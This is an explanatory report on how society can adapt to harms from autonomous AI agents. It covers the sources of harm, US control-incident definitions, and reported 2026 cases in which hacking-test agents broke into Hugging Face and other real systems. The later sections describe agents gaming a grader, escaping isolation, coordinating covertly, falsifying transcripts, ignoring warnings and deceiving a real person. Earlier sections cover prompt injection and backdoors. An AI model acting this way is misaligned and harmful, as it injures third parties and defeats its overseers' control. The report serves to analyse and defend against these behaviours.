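# Societal adaptation to harms caused by autonomous AI agents

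## What is societal adaptation, and what does it assume about the person doing harm?

Societal adaptation to AI means changing laws, institutions, infrastructure and habits so that AI capabilities that are already available do less harm. In climate policy, governments cut emissions to limit climate change, and they adapt to the warming that happens anyway by building flood defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI, and defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

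Road safety is another precedent. Bernardi's essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Speed limits, safety campaigns and a changed attitude to drink-driving contributed to the fall. Airbags and crumple zones did too, but those are changes to the car itself, so the parallel with societal adaptation is slightly inexact.

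Bernardi and colleagues call the AI equivalent of redesigning the car a capability-modifying intervention. Some of these interventions affect what companies build. A developer can decline to create a dangerous capability, or train a model to refuse harmful requests. Others affect who gets the system and on what terms. A company can release a model in stages, or keep it on its own servers and cut off customers who break the rules.

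Such measures become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering every system above a fixed level of capability would eventually reach small firms and perhaps private citizens, which the researchers consider impractical and undesirable. Some developers also leave safeguards out, and small teams who hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can remove them cheaply. Safeguards that work block good uses along with bad ones. A model that will not discuss virology is no help to a medical student studying the subject. Bernardi and colleagues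 still call modifying capabilities crucial, and they warn developers not to treat adaptation as a licence for risky releases.

### The chain from capability to harm

The framework follows an AI capability through five steps, from its development to its effects on the world. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get into an organisation's systems by sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

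| Step | In the phishing example | What can act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages | Development intervention |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, a cybercriminal among them | Diffusion intervention |
| Use | The criminal automates phishing messages to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance |
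| Initial harm | The criminal gains access to sensitive information | Defence |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the information, copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy |

Avoidance makes an attempt less likely. Companies can make it harder for the criminal to get the staff names and contact details he needs, and governments can threaten punishment. Military strategists would call hiding the contact details deterrence by denial, and the threat of prison deterrence by punishment. In this framework, punishment counts as avoidance rather than remedy, even though courts impose it after the crime, because the threat can discourage someone who is still deciding whether to try.

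Defence assumes that an attempt will be made and aims to make it fail. Firms can install tools that flag suspect messages and train staff to recognise phishing. They can also restrict the most sensitive files to a handful of employees, who need approval from colleagues to open them.

Remedy applies once the criminal has broken into the manufacturer's servers. If the manufacturer has planted false documents there, the foreign buyer cannot be sure that what it bought is real. Documents alone are often not enough to build a weapon, so governments can also make it less attractive for engineers with the relevant know-how to work for that buyer. Bernardi's essay applies the same framework to an ordinary financial scam, where the measures are more familiar: visible enforcement of the law, better spam filters, and insurance or a compensation scheme for people who lose money.

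The boundary between defence and remedy depends on where the initial harm falls. Bernardi and colleagues define the initial harm roughly as an event that would, by default, leave someone worse off or violate a right of theirs. "By default" allows for a remedy good enough that the person ends up losing nothing. In misuse, the initial harm is easy to identify because it is the first success in somebody's plan. An accident involves no plan, and Bernardi and colleagues concede that analysts then have more freedom to stipulate what counts as the initial harm. This hardly matters for phishing, but it could matter a good deal for software that does damage gradually, because analysts could disagree about whether the same measure is a defence or a remedy.

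Bernardi's essay treated largely automated phishing as a hypothetical. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, describes it as part of the present threat. AI makes high-quality phishing content possible, and attackers have begun to automate several stages of an attack with minimal human input. In one of the report's cases, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, the second check at login that many banks require. Basic defences like this check are still useful, whether a person or an AI system enters the password.

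### Adaptation as a cycle

Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about their merits, so a measure's inclusion in the scheme is not evidence that it works. To find out which measures are worth having, they propose a cycle in which society identifies and assesses the risks from advanced AI, looks for possible responses and compares them, then implements the chosen ones and measures their effect. The results inform the next assessment. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going.

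For phishing, a first round might start by testing how persuasive a new model's messages are. A company could then try staff training in some offices and stricter access rules in others, and count the break-ins in each. The paper recommends comparing cost and the effect on beneficial activity as well as the reduction in harm. It also lists possible sources of information: figures on computing use before a model exists, evaluations before its release, usage statistics and activity logs after release, and incident reports.

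The main weakness of adaptation is that it takes time. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than tobacco did. AI's part in a given harm is also often indirect, which can stall the cycle at its first step. Some harms may do permanent damage the first time they occur, before society can learn from them. Bernardi and colleagues raise all of these difficulties, and their answer is mostly that society should start adapting earlier and spend more on it.

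Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, later proposed indicators of how well a society can cope with AI risks and adapt to them. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, reworked the indicators to assess companies that deploy AI. Assessing companies responds to a fair objection, which Simons and colleagues raise, that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave the people downstream responsible for adjusting to it. A company that sells an AI product chooses how much the product does unsupervised and what safeguards come with it. Those choices affect society's exposure to harm, so it makes sense to assess the company as well as how everyone else copes. Simons and colleagues also cite Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* on why individual organisations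 tend to invest too little in resilience, which is that its benefits spread so widely.

### Use without a user

The third step of the chain is called "use", which suggests a user. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "operation" would be more general, because some cases of losing control over an AI system have no user. They also count accidents as use, and one of their three longer examples concerns institutions that hand over more and more decisions to AI without anyone meaning harm. The framework therefore covers harm without a culprit, although the example they follow through every step has one.

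The footnote becomes important with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace agents to the people behind them, describes an agent that a business uses to reduce cancellations. Messages that make customers feel guilty keep them from leaving, so the agent sends more and harsher ones until they amount to harassment.

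Suppose the business is a gym that pays a marketing firm to run the agent. The gym is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The marketing firm is the operator, because it runs the agent and can change its permissions or switch it off. If the gym ran the agent itself, it would be both principal and operator. A member who receives forty reproachful messages from the agent is a third party, someone affected by the agent who is neither its principal nor its operator.

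The gym wanted fewer cancellations, the marketing firm wanted a satisfied client, and nobody set out to harass anyone. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, covers a related but more serious kind of case. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates in the AI system. It does not require a break-in, and an unauthorised payment can qualify. Whether the gym's messages would qualify depends on the limits the marketing firm had set, explicitly or implicitly.

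The gym's owner may well not see the trouble coming. People gradually learned to protect themselves against earlier internet threats, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a report on a two-week experiment with autonomous agents, argues that users do not yet widely understand what it means to delegate authority to an agent that keeps running, and that their understanding may not keep up with the technology. This is the researchers' judgement rather than something they measured, but if they are right, defences can rely less on public awareness.

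### What the phishing example takes for granted

Comparing the gym's agent with the phishing criminal shows that the measures against phishing depend on assumptions about the criminal. The following must be true of the criminal for the measures to work as described, though Bernardi and colleagues do not list them as assumptions.

First, the criminal intends the harm. Intent gives the law something to condemn, and it helps defenders predict what will be targeted, since a thief who wants secrets will go where they are kept. The planted documents mislead only someone who is looking for documents. The gym's agent was not looking for any, and a company that protects itself by asking who might want to hurt it would not have thought of the agent.

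Investigators can also find the criminal often enough to matter. Punishment and compensation from the wrongdoer both depend on this, although insurance does not. Chocron and colleagues note that human attackers are hard to trace too, but they worry about the volume of incidents agents can generate. Investigators can trace a single incident to the person responsible through platform records, payments and legal requests, but every case takes its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can generate incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

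Adaptation also relies on fear of punishment, but a penalty deters only someone who can anticipate it and stands to lose by it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compared theories of crime with 18 incidents involving AI systems and found nothing in the record corresponding to the anticipation of sanctions that classical deterrence depends on. The consequences fell on developers, their partners and the victims, not on the agents. Theories built on opportunity fitted better, because they explain an offence by a reachable target and the lack of a capable guardian, without reference to motive. The study covered only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. It does suggest that the search for measures that still work against AI agents should start with access limits and second login checks, before criminal penalties.

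Societal adaptation assumes that criminals work at human speed, which is easy to miss because it was true of nearly all crime. In a phishing scheme without AI agents, someone has to pick the targets, read the replies and find a buyer. Simons and colleagues argue that the need for human labour makes harmful projects harder to scale, whether or not anyone means harm, and that the friction of working together helps people notice problems and change course. Much of remedy happens in the time between a break-in and its consequences, when a firm can still change its passwords and warn its customers. The multi-stage attacks in GAO's assessment suggest that this time is already getting shorter when criminals use agents, so speed is a problem even when the intent to harm is clear.

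Finally, arresting a criminal stops that person from sending messages, even if the rest of the gang carries on. Holding someone responsible for an agent doesn't by itself stop the agent. A court could fine the gym while the messages continued. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise organisations to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and to restrict the ways it could persist, especially channels for copying a model's weights.

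These assumptions can fail one at a time. A fine would not deter the gym's agent, but the gym knows which firm runs it, and the firm can switch it off the same day. A fraudster's agent may serve a clear criminal intent and still act faster than any investigator. For a given agent, the question is which assumptions fail, and which measures of avoidance, defence and remedy fail with them.

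## Who is the source of the harm when an AI agent causes it?

The right response to a harmful act by an AI agent depends on where the act came from. The threat of prison may deter a thief who uses an agent, but it won't prevent harm from a badly worded instruction. Harms from agents fall into three groups. In malicious use, a person intends the harm and uses an agent to cause it. In faulty delegation, nobody intends the harm, but someone has poorly specified the task, its limits or its supervision. The third group is self-originated goals, where an agent pursues an aim that neither its principal nor an attacker gave it.

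Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made similar distinctions in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They warned that malicious actors could build undesirable goals into AI systems, and that well-meaning developers could create systems with unintended goals. They also expected companies and governments to hand over control voluntarily, because competitors who stopped paying people to check AI decisions would outpace those who didn't. This goes beyond faulty delegation, since an organisation under such pressure may hand over control even though it knows it should be checking.

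A self-originated goal is one that nobody chose for the AI system, but it still has a cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two ways in which training can produce a goal that nobody wanted. In specification gaming, the developers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to pursue it. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits all its training examples but leads it to act in unintended ways in new situations.

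### One bank transfer, four sources

Three facts usually show which group a harm belongs to: who chose the goal, who chose the means, and what the principal knew. Suppose an AI agent transfers £9,000 from a bakery's bank account to an account the bakery has never paid before, and the bakery's owner did not approve the transfer. This could have happened in at least four ways.

If a criminal bought the bakery's stolen banking password and ordered his own agent to take the money, he is the agent's principal and the bakery is a third party.

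In the other versions, the bakery's own bookkeeping agent makes the payment, and the owner is both principal and operator. An attacker might email her an invoice with hidden text that the agent reads as an order to pay him. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Or the owner tells the agent to cut the cost of flour. A new supplier offers a discount in return for a large deposit, and the agent pays the deposit. The owner never said whether it could commit that much money.

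Finally, the owner may have asked the agent only to keep the books, but the agent pays a cloud-computing company to run a second copy of itself. Nobody asked it to do this, and nothing it had read suggested it.

| Transfer | Who chose the end? | Who chose the means? | What did the principal know? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's order | The criminal | The criminal, perhaps leaving details to his agent | That the money was stolen | Malicious use |
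| Hidden text | The attacker | The attacker | Nothing | Malicious use by an outsider |
| Flour deposit | The owner | The agent | That the agent could spend money, but not that it would pay this deposit | Faulty delegation |
| Cloud payment | Neither the owner nor an attacker | The agent | Nothing | Self-originated goal |

Societal adaptation was meant from the start for cases like the criminal's order to his agent. A second login check would probably have stopped him, and if it hadn't, the police could look for him and a court could punish him. Fixing his agent would achieve little, because he could switch to another or log in himself.

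The police should look for whoever wrote the hidden text, but the bakery also has to stop its agent from following instructions from strangers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests both cleaning up incoming text before the agent acts on it and keeping the agent away from websites known to carry malicious text. Neither measure stops every attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says prompt injections are particularly hard to defend against because the text comes from places that neither the user nor the developer controls.

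There is nobody to arrest over the flour deposit, but the owner can ask the supplier for a refund and give the agent a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers. After the cloud payment, she should cut off the agent's access to the account and ask the cloud company to shut down the copy. Rewording her instruction would help little, because the instruction didn't cause the payment. She should also tell the developer what happened, since other businesses may be running the same model.

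If the bank had required the owner's approval for any new payee, it would have held up three of the four transfers, the ones her own agent tried to make, whatever the cause. She could have taken that precaution without first working out where harm comes from. The source matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to call the police, rewrite the task or stop using the model.

The principal's knowledge can also change. When the gym's agent began sending harsh messages to members who wanted to cancel, the gym was guilty of faulty delegation at most. If the gym then reads the complaints and leaves the agent running because cancellations are down, it becomes hard to call the harassment unintended.

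### What US agencies count as a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA approached the problem by asking whether anyone had instructed the agent. They count an uninstructed action as a control incident only if it breaches stated or implied limits meant to set the scope of the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. The breach can happen while an organisation is developing, testing or using the agent, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because President Trump ordered the change in September 2026, though Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

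The agencies also count an attacker's orders as instructions, so they treat a hijacked agent as an instructed one. They take the same view of a model with a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted. The hidden-text transfer is therefore not primarily a control incident, even though the agent did something its owner would never have wanted.

The cloud payment is a control incident if £9,000 is significant and the instruction to keep the books implies that the agent shouldn't rent computers. The flour deposit is harder to classify, because an owner who asks for lower costs has presumably implied some limit on spending, but she and the supplier might disagree about what that limit was.

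The agencies' test refers to the operator, who is not always the principal. If an outside accountancy firm ran the agent and told it to steal from the bakery, the definition would exclude the theft because it was instructed. The bakery, as the principal, would still have lost its money to an agent acting in its name. Asking what the principal knew makes this difference clear.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the agent had prepared the cloud payment and the owner had happened to spot it before it went out, that would plausibly count as a near-miss. The bakery would have lost nothing and would have learned that its controls had a gap.

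The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that makes payments, moves machinery or contacts outsiders without authorisation. A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident. If an agent breaks into a supplier's computers without instruction, the agent is the source of the harm and the supplier's computers are the target. In the hidden-text case, the attacker first targets the bakery's agent and then uses it as a tool.

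NIST includes more than control incidents in incident management. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people that May, covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### How other schemes would sort the transfers

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced an MIT database whose 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. The database records which entity causes each risk (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether the risk is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. "Intentional" here covers any outcome expected from pursuing a goal, so the researchers can apply the term to an AI system without claiming that the system has a mind.

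Shah and colleagues sort risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from those against a hostile AI system. In misuse, the user deliberately has the system cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and in a mistake it does so unknowingly. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which covers effects on jobs and human autonomy.

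None of these works discusses the bakery, but their definitions suggest roughly the following.

| Transfer | NIST, NSA and CISA | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's order | Not a control incident | Misuse | Human, intentional | Malicious use |
| Hidden text | Not primarily a control incident | Closest to misuse | Human, intentional | A malfunction that an attacker induced |
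| Flour deposit | Control incident if it broke an implied limit | Mistake | Human or "other", unintentional | Malfunction (reliability) |
| Cloud payment | Control incident | Misalignment | AI, intentional | Malfunction (loss of control only in extreme cases) |

The schemes agree about the criminal and differ most over the cloud payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for situations in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and treats today's unwanted behaviour as a reliability problem. This distinction by severity makes sense in a report about extreme risks. It is less useful for someone handling incidents, because a payment that the bank can reverse may come from the same fault as one that can't be reversed.

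Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent, which leaves out the owner. Suppose a developer secretly built the bookkeeping agent to spend its customers' money on the developer's own services. The agent would be doing what its developer intended, so by their definition it would not be misaligned. If we instead classify harms by who chose the goal, this case is malicious use by the developer.

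The flour deposit shows how hard it can be to name one cause. Of the risks they could code, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and put 21% under "other", which includes risks from the interaction between the two. They acknowledge that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, because many risks arise from both together. They have not yet tested whether outside users would code new risks the same way. The percentages describe what authors have written about and don't measure how often each kind of harm happens.

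### Cases that fit badly

Suppose the owner had told the agent to pay no deposit above £1,000 without asking her, and it paid the £9,000 anyway to get the cheaper flour. The agent was pursuing her goal, so this is not a case of a self-originated goal. But calling it faulty delegation seems unfair, because her instruction was clear. At most, she can be faulted for relying on the agent to keep the limit when she could have had the bank enforce it. The case is simple under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, since the payment was uninstructed and broke an explicit limit. Their definition handles cases of forbidden means better than the three-way sorting does, because it doesn't depend on whose goal the agent was serving.

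An AI system can also come to treat a means as an end. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that its developers reward whenever its code goes into use. It learns to aim at getting code accepted, which at first looks much like aiming to write good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, with more permissions and less oversight, it arranges to put code into use without any review. At the beginning, an observer would have seen an assigned goal and some corner-cutting. By the end, the system has gradually acquired an aim that its developers never chose, with no single moment when the change occurred.

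Many harms have more than one source. The hidden text worked because an attacker wrote it and because the owner let her agent pay strangers without asking her. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* looks in each incident for choices in the system's design, circumstances around it, and the agent's own errors, which cause the harm most directly but arise from the other two. Shah and colleagues also say that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything. For a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, they recommend starting with the measures for both misuse and misalignment.

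Combining measures is sensible, but a measure that reduces harm from one source can increase harm from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but the same tension could arise at the bakery. Training an agent to follow its principal's orders more faithfully should make it less likely to rent computers for itself, but it also makes the agent more useful to a criminal. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, and they particularly emphasize good governance to limit misuse.

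When several agents are involved, the harm may have no single source. For example, one firm's agent misreads an invoice and reports a debt, a second firm's agent passes the report on, and a bakery's agent pays. Each owner may have delegated with reasonable care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that errors can spread between agents in this way, and that agents built on the same model may fail together. It had little evidence of either from systems in use. It also noted that assigning liability is especially hard when it is unclear where a failure began.

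Shah and colleagues would call a harm from AI agents structural if no change to one person or one system would have prevented it. They describe structural risks as slow enough that society has, in principle, plenty of time to respond, but a run of mistaken payments between agents could meet this definition and be over in a minute. Existing frameworks offer little help with such cases, as only 7% of those that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mention risks from multiple agents. The obvious place to intervene is whatever the agents share, such as the payment system, where a bank could delay unusual transfers without working out whose agent was to blame.

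### Can anyone tell what an agent was aiming at?

A more basic objection is that nobody can infer an agent's aim from its behaviour. Suppose the bakery's agent had paid the cloud company for extra computing power instead of a copy of itself. It might have been using extravagant means to pursue an assigned goal, such as finishing the accounts sooner, or it might have been gathering resources for an aim of its own. The bank statement would be the same in both cases, and the agent's log might be too.

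*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises a related doubt about research into AI "scheming", the alleged pursuit of hidden goals by AI systems. It says this research repeats some of the errors of method made in the 1960s and 1970s by researchers trying to show that apes could learn language. In both fields, researchers had reasons to want a particular answer. The paper accepts that future systems may well scheme and finds good practice in some existing studies, but it argues that the evidence so far supports weaker conclusions than people have drawn from it.

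More testing may not resolve the doubt. Bengio and colleagues caution in their 2024 paper that advanced systems might behave differently when they are being evaluated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Shah and colleagues avoid part of the problem by saying that a system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. Researchers might detect the reason with a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity. If an agent jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the joke is a mistake.

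This is clearer than guessing at motives, but it is broad. It counts a lending model that scores minority applicants lower as misaligned, though few people would say such a model has goals of its own. A baker also cannot inspect the inside of a model on the afternoon her money disappears.

To find out what instructions an agent had, responders can look at what the operator told it, what outside text it had read and what it had permission to do. If the operator ordered a harmful payment, they investigate the operator. If the order came from text a stranger wrote, they look for the stranger and block the route by which the text reached the agent. If they find no order and the payment broke a limit, they treat it as a control incident and stop the agent, whether it was overeager or had an aim of its own.

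Researchers can also study past incidents without deciding what the agents were trying to do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) narrowed 3,754 records from two public databases to 695 incidents and classified them by what had gone wrong between the agents and the people who used or encountered them.

Sorting by instruction can still give the wrong answer. A backdoor may leave no trace in the log, and an operator who gave an incriminating order has good reason to delete it, so a missing instruction doesn't prove that none was given. Sorting by instruction also doesn't settle what to do once the agent has stopped. If the agent was only overeager, a spending cap and a better-defined task may be enough to justify giving it access to the accounts again. If it had an aim of its own, the cap might block the next payment, but the agent would still have that aim, and so might agents at every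 other business that uses the same model.

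## What have AI agents already done to outsiders without being told to?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack practice targets in an isolated environment, and nobody had told the agents to access Hugging Face. By the end of the month, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic had also found that agents in their own hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations.

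### The break-in at Hugging Face

In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code, called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, there were 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the most the models could do.

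Warning signs appeared well before the break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, although the agents were supposed to be working separately. The team also saw agents accessing the internet against OpenAI's rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

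By 4 July the agents were so active that they knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, so they rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had got past their isolation again and set up a new board.

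On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on the public trail the agents left, reports that they also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test and ignored a warning from the company.

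In addition to what they did at Hugging Face, the agents used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's late July update to its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses AI to sort security alerts. Finding out whose agents they were took longer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at the time which model was behind it.

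| July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | Locks out the agents still in its systems | Doesn't know that its agents are responsible |
| 16th | Discloses the intrusion and reports it to the police | Still doesn't know |
| 17th | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data |
| 19th | | Receives an alert about activity in its own research network, and sees no link |
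| 20th | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and gets in touch |
| 21st | | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the 20th to ask it to cancel the credentials. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. Identifying the source took nine days from the first compromise and four from the public disclosure.

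Discovery could easily have taken longer. Agents set off the alert on 19 July by going on to attack OpenAI's own research network, not by anything they did to Hugging Face. If they had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, its staff might not have looked for the files that contained the credentials.

Stopping the agents took longer still. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find and stop every version, even though it owned the models and the computers they ran on. It halted the active ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating the alert, and blocked the test entirely on 20 July. By 23 July it had reports that everything running on the main model's family had shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found one more version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

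### Cleaning up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of programs that agents had started. OpenAI then began rebuilding the compromised part of its research network.

Hugging Face had more to rebuild, and replaced about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the company's machines. Staff struggled to tell it from genuinely malicious code, so they rebuilt any machine they were unsure about.

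The number of actions the agents took also made the investigation harder, because an investigator had to work out which ones had succeeded. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that three responses worked: replacing credentials in bulk, rebuilding machines from clean copies, and using AI to reconstruct the events. All three were remedies, used after defences had failed at both companies. Those defences may still have limited the damage, since Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The best chance to prevent the intrusion was probably in June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run.

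Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July was probably only part of what ended the attack. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. The independent investigators who later studied the incident think an outside process killed them unexpectedly. By the time Hugging Face locked out the rest, activity had fallen sharply.

OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated throughout the clean-up, though Hugging Face's chief executive also asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

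### What the agents were after

The independent investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model on a task, had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those in the attack were runs of one internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

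The agents were trying to pass their test, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But under their instructions, only the intended flaw counted, and they concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Much of the activity on the board was then aimed at fooling this scorer. Agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

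OpenAI's version of the scorer never read the transcripts. The agents could have handed in the flags on the first evening and passed, so the attack gained them nothing. The instructions were an attempt at avoidance, but they backfired because the prospect of being failed for cheating gave the agents a reason to attack another company.

In July, OpenAI said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think this was a weaker motive, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives weight to both motives. It says that in many cases, agents that had found the right flag were still working to exploit Hugging Face days later because of what they believed about the scorer.

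The counts are less certain than they look because the investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

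### The UK institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the government. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems during a hacking test, and contained the activity within about an hour. The agents were easy to identify because AISI was running them itself.

AISI ran the test 122 times, with several models, and found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. AISI called one sequence by Mythos 5 the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive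 behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had also turned off the developers' cyber safety filters and, apart from the scope of the task, left little in place to discourage or block an attack. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, but according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts against outsiders failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm. The quick shutdown kept the agents from trying again, and there was much less to repair than at Hugging Face.

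### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed the cases itself, so nobody had to trace an unknown attacker. But defences had failed in both the test environment and the systems the models reached.

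In a later assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to end the task, which is a small success for avoidance. Each incident involved a single agent, and no agent tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic tested whether the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely.

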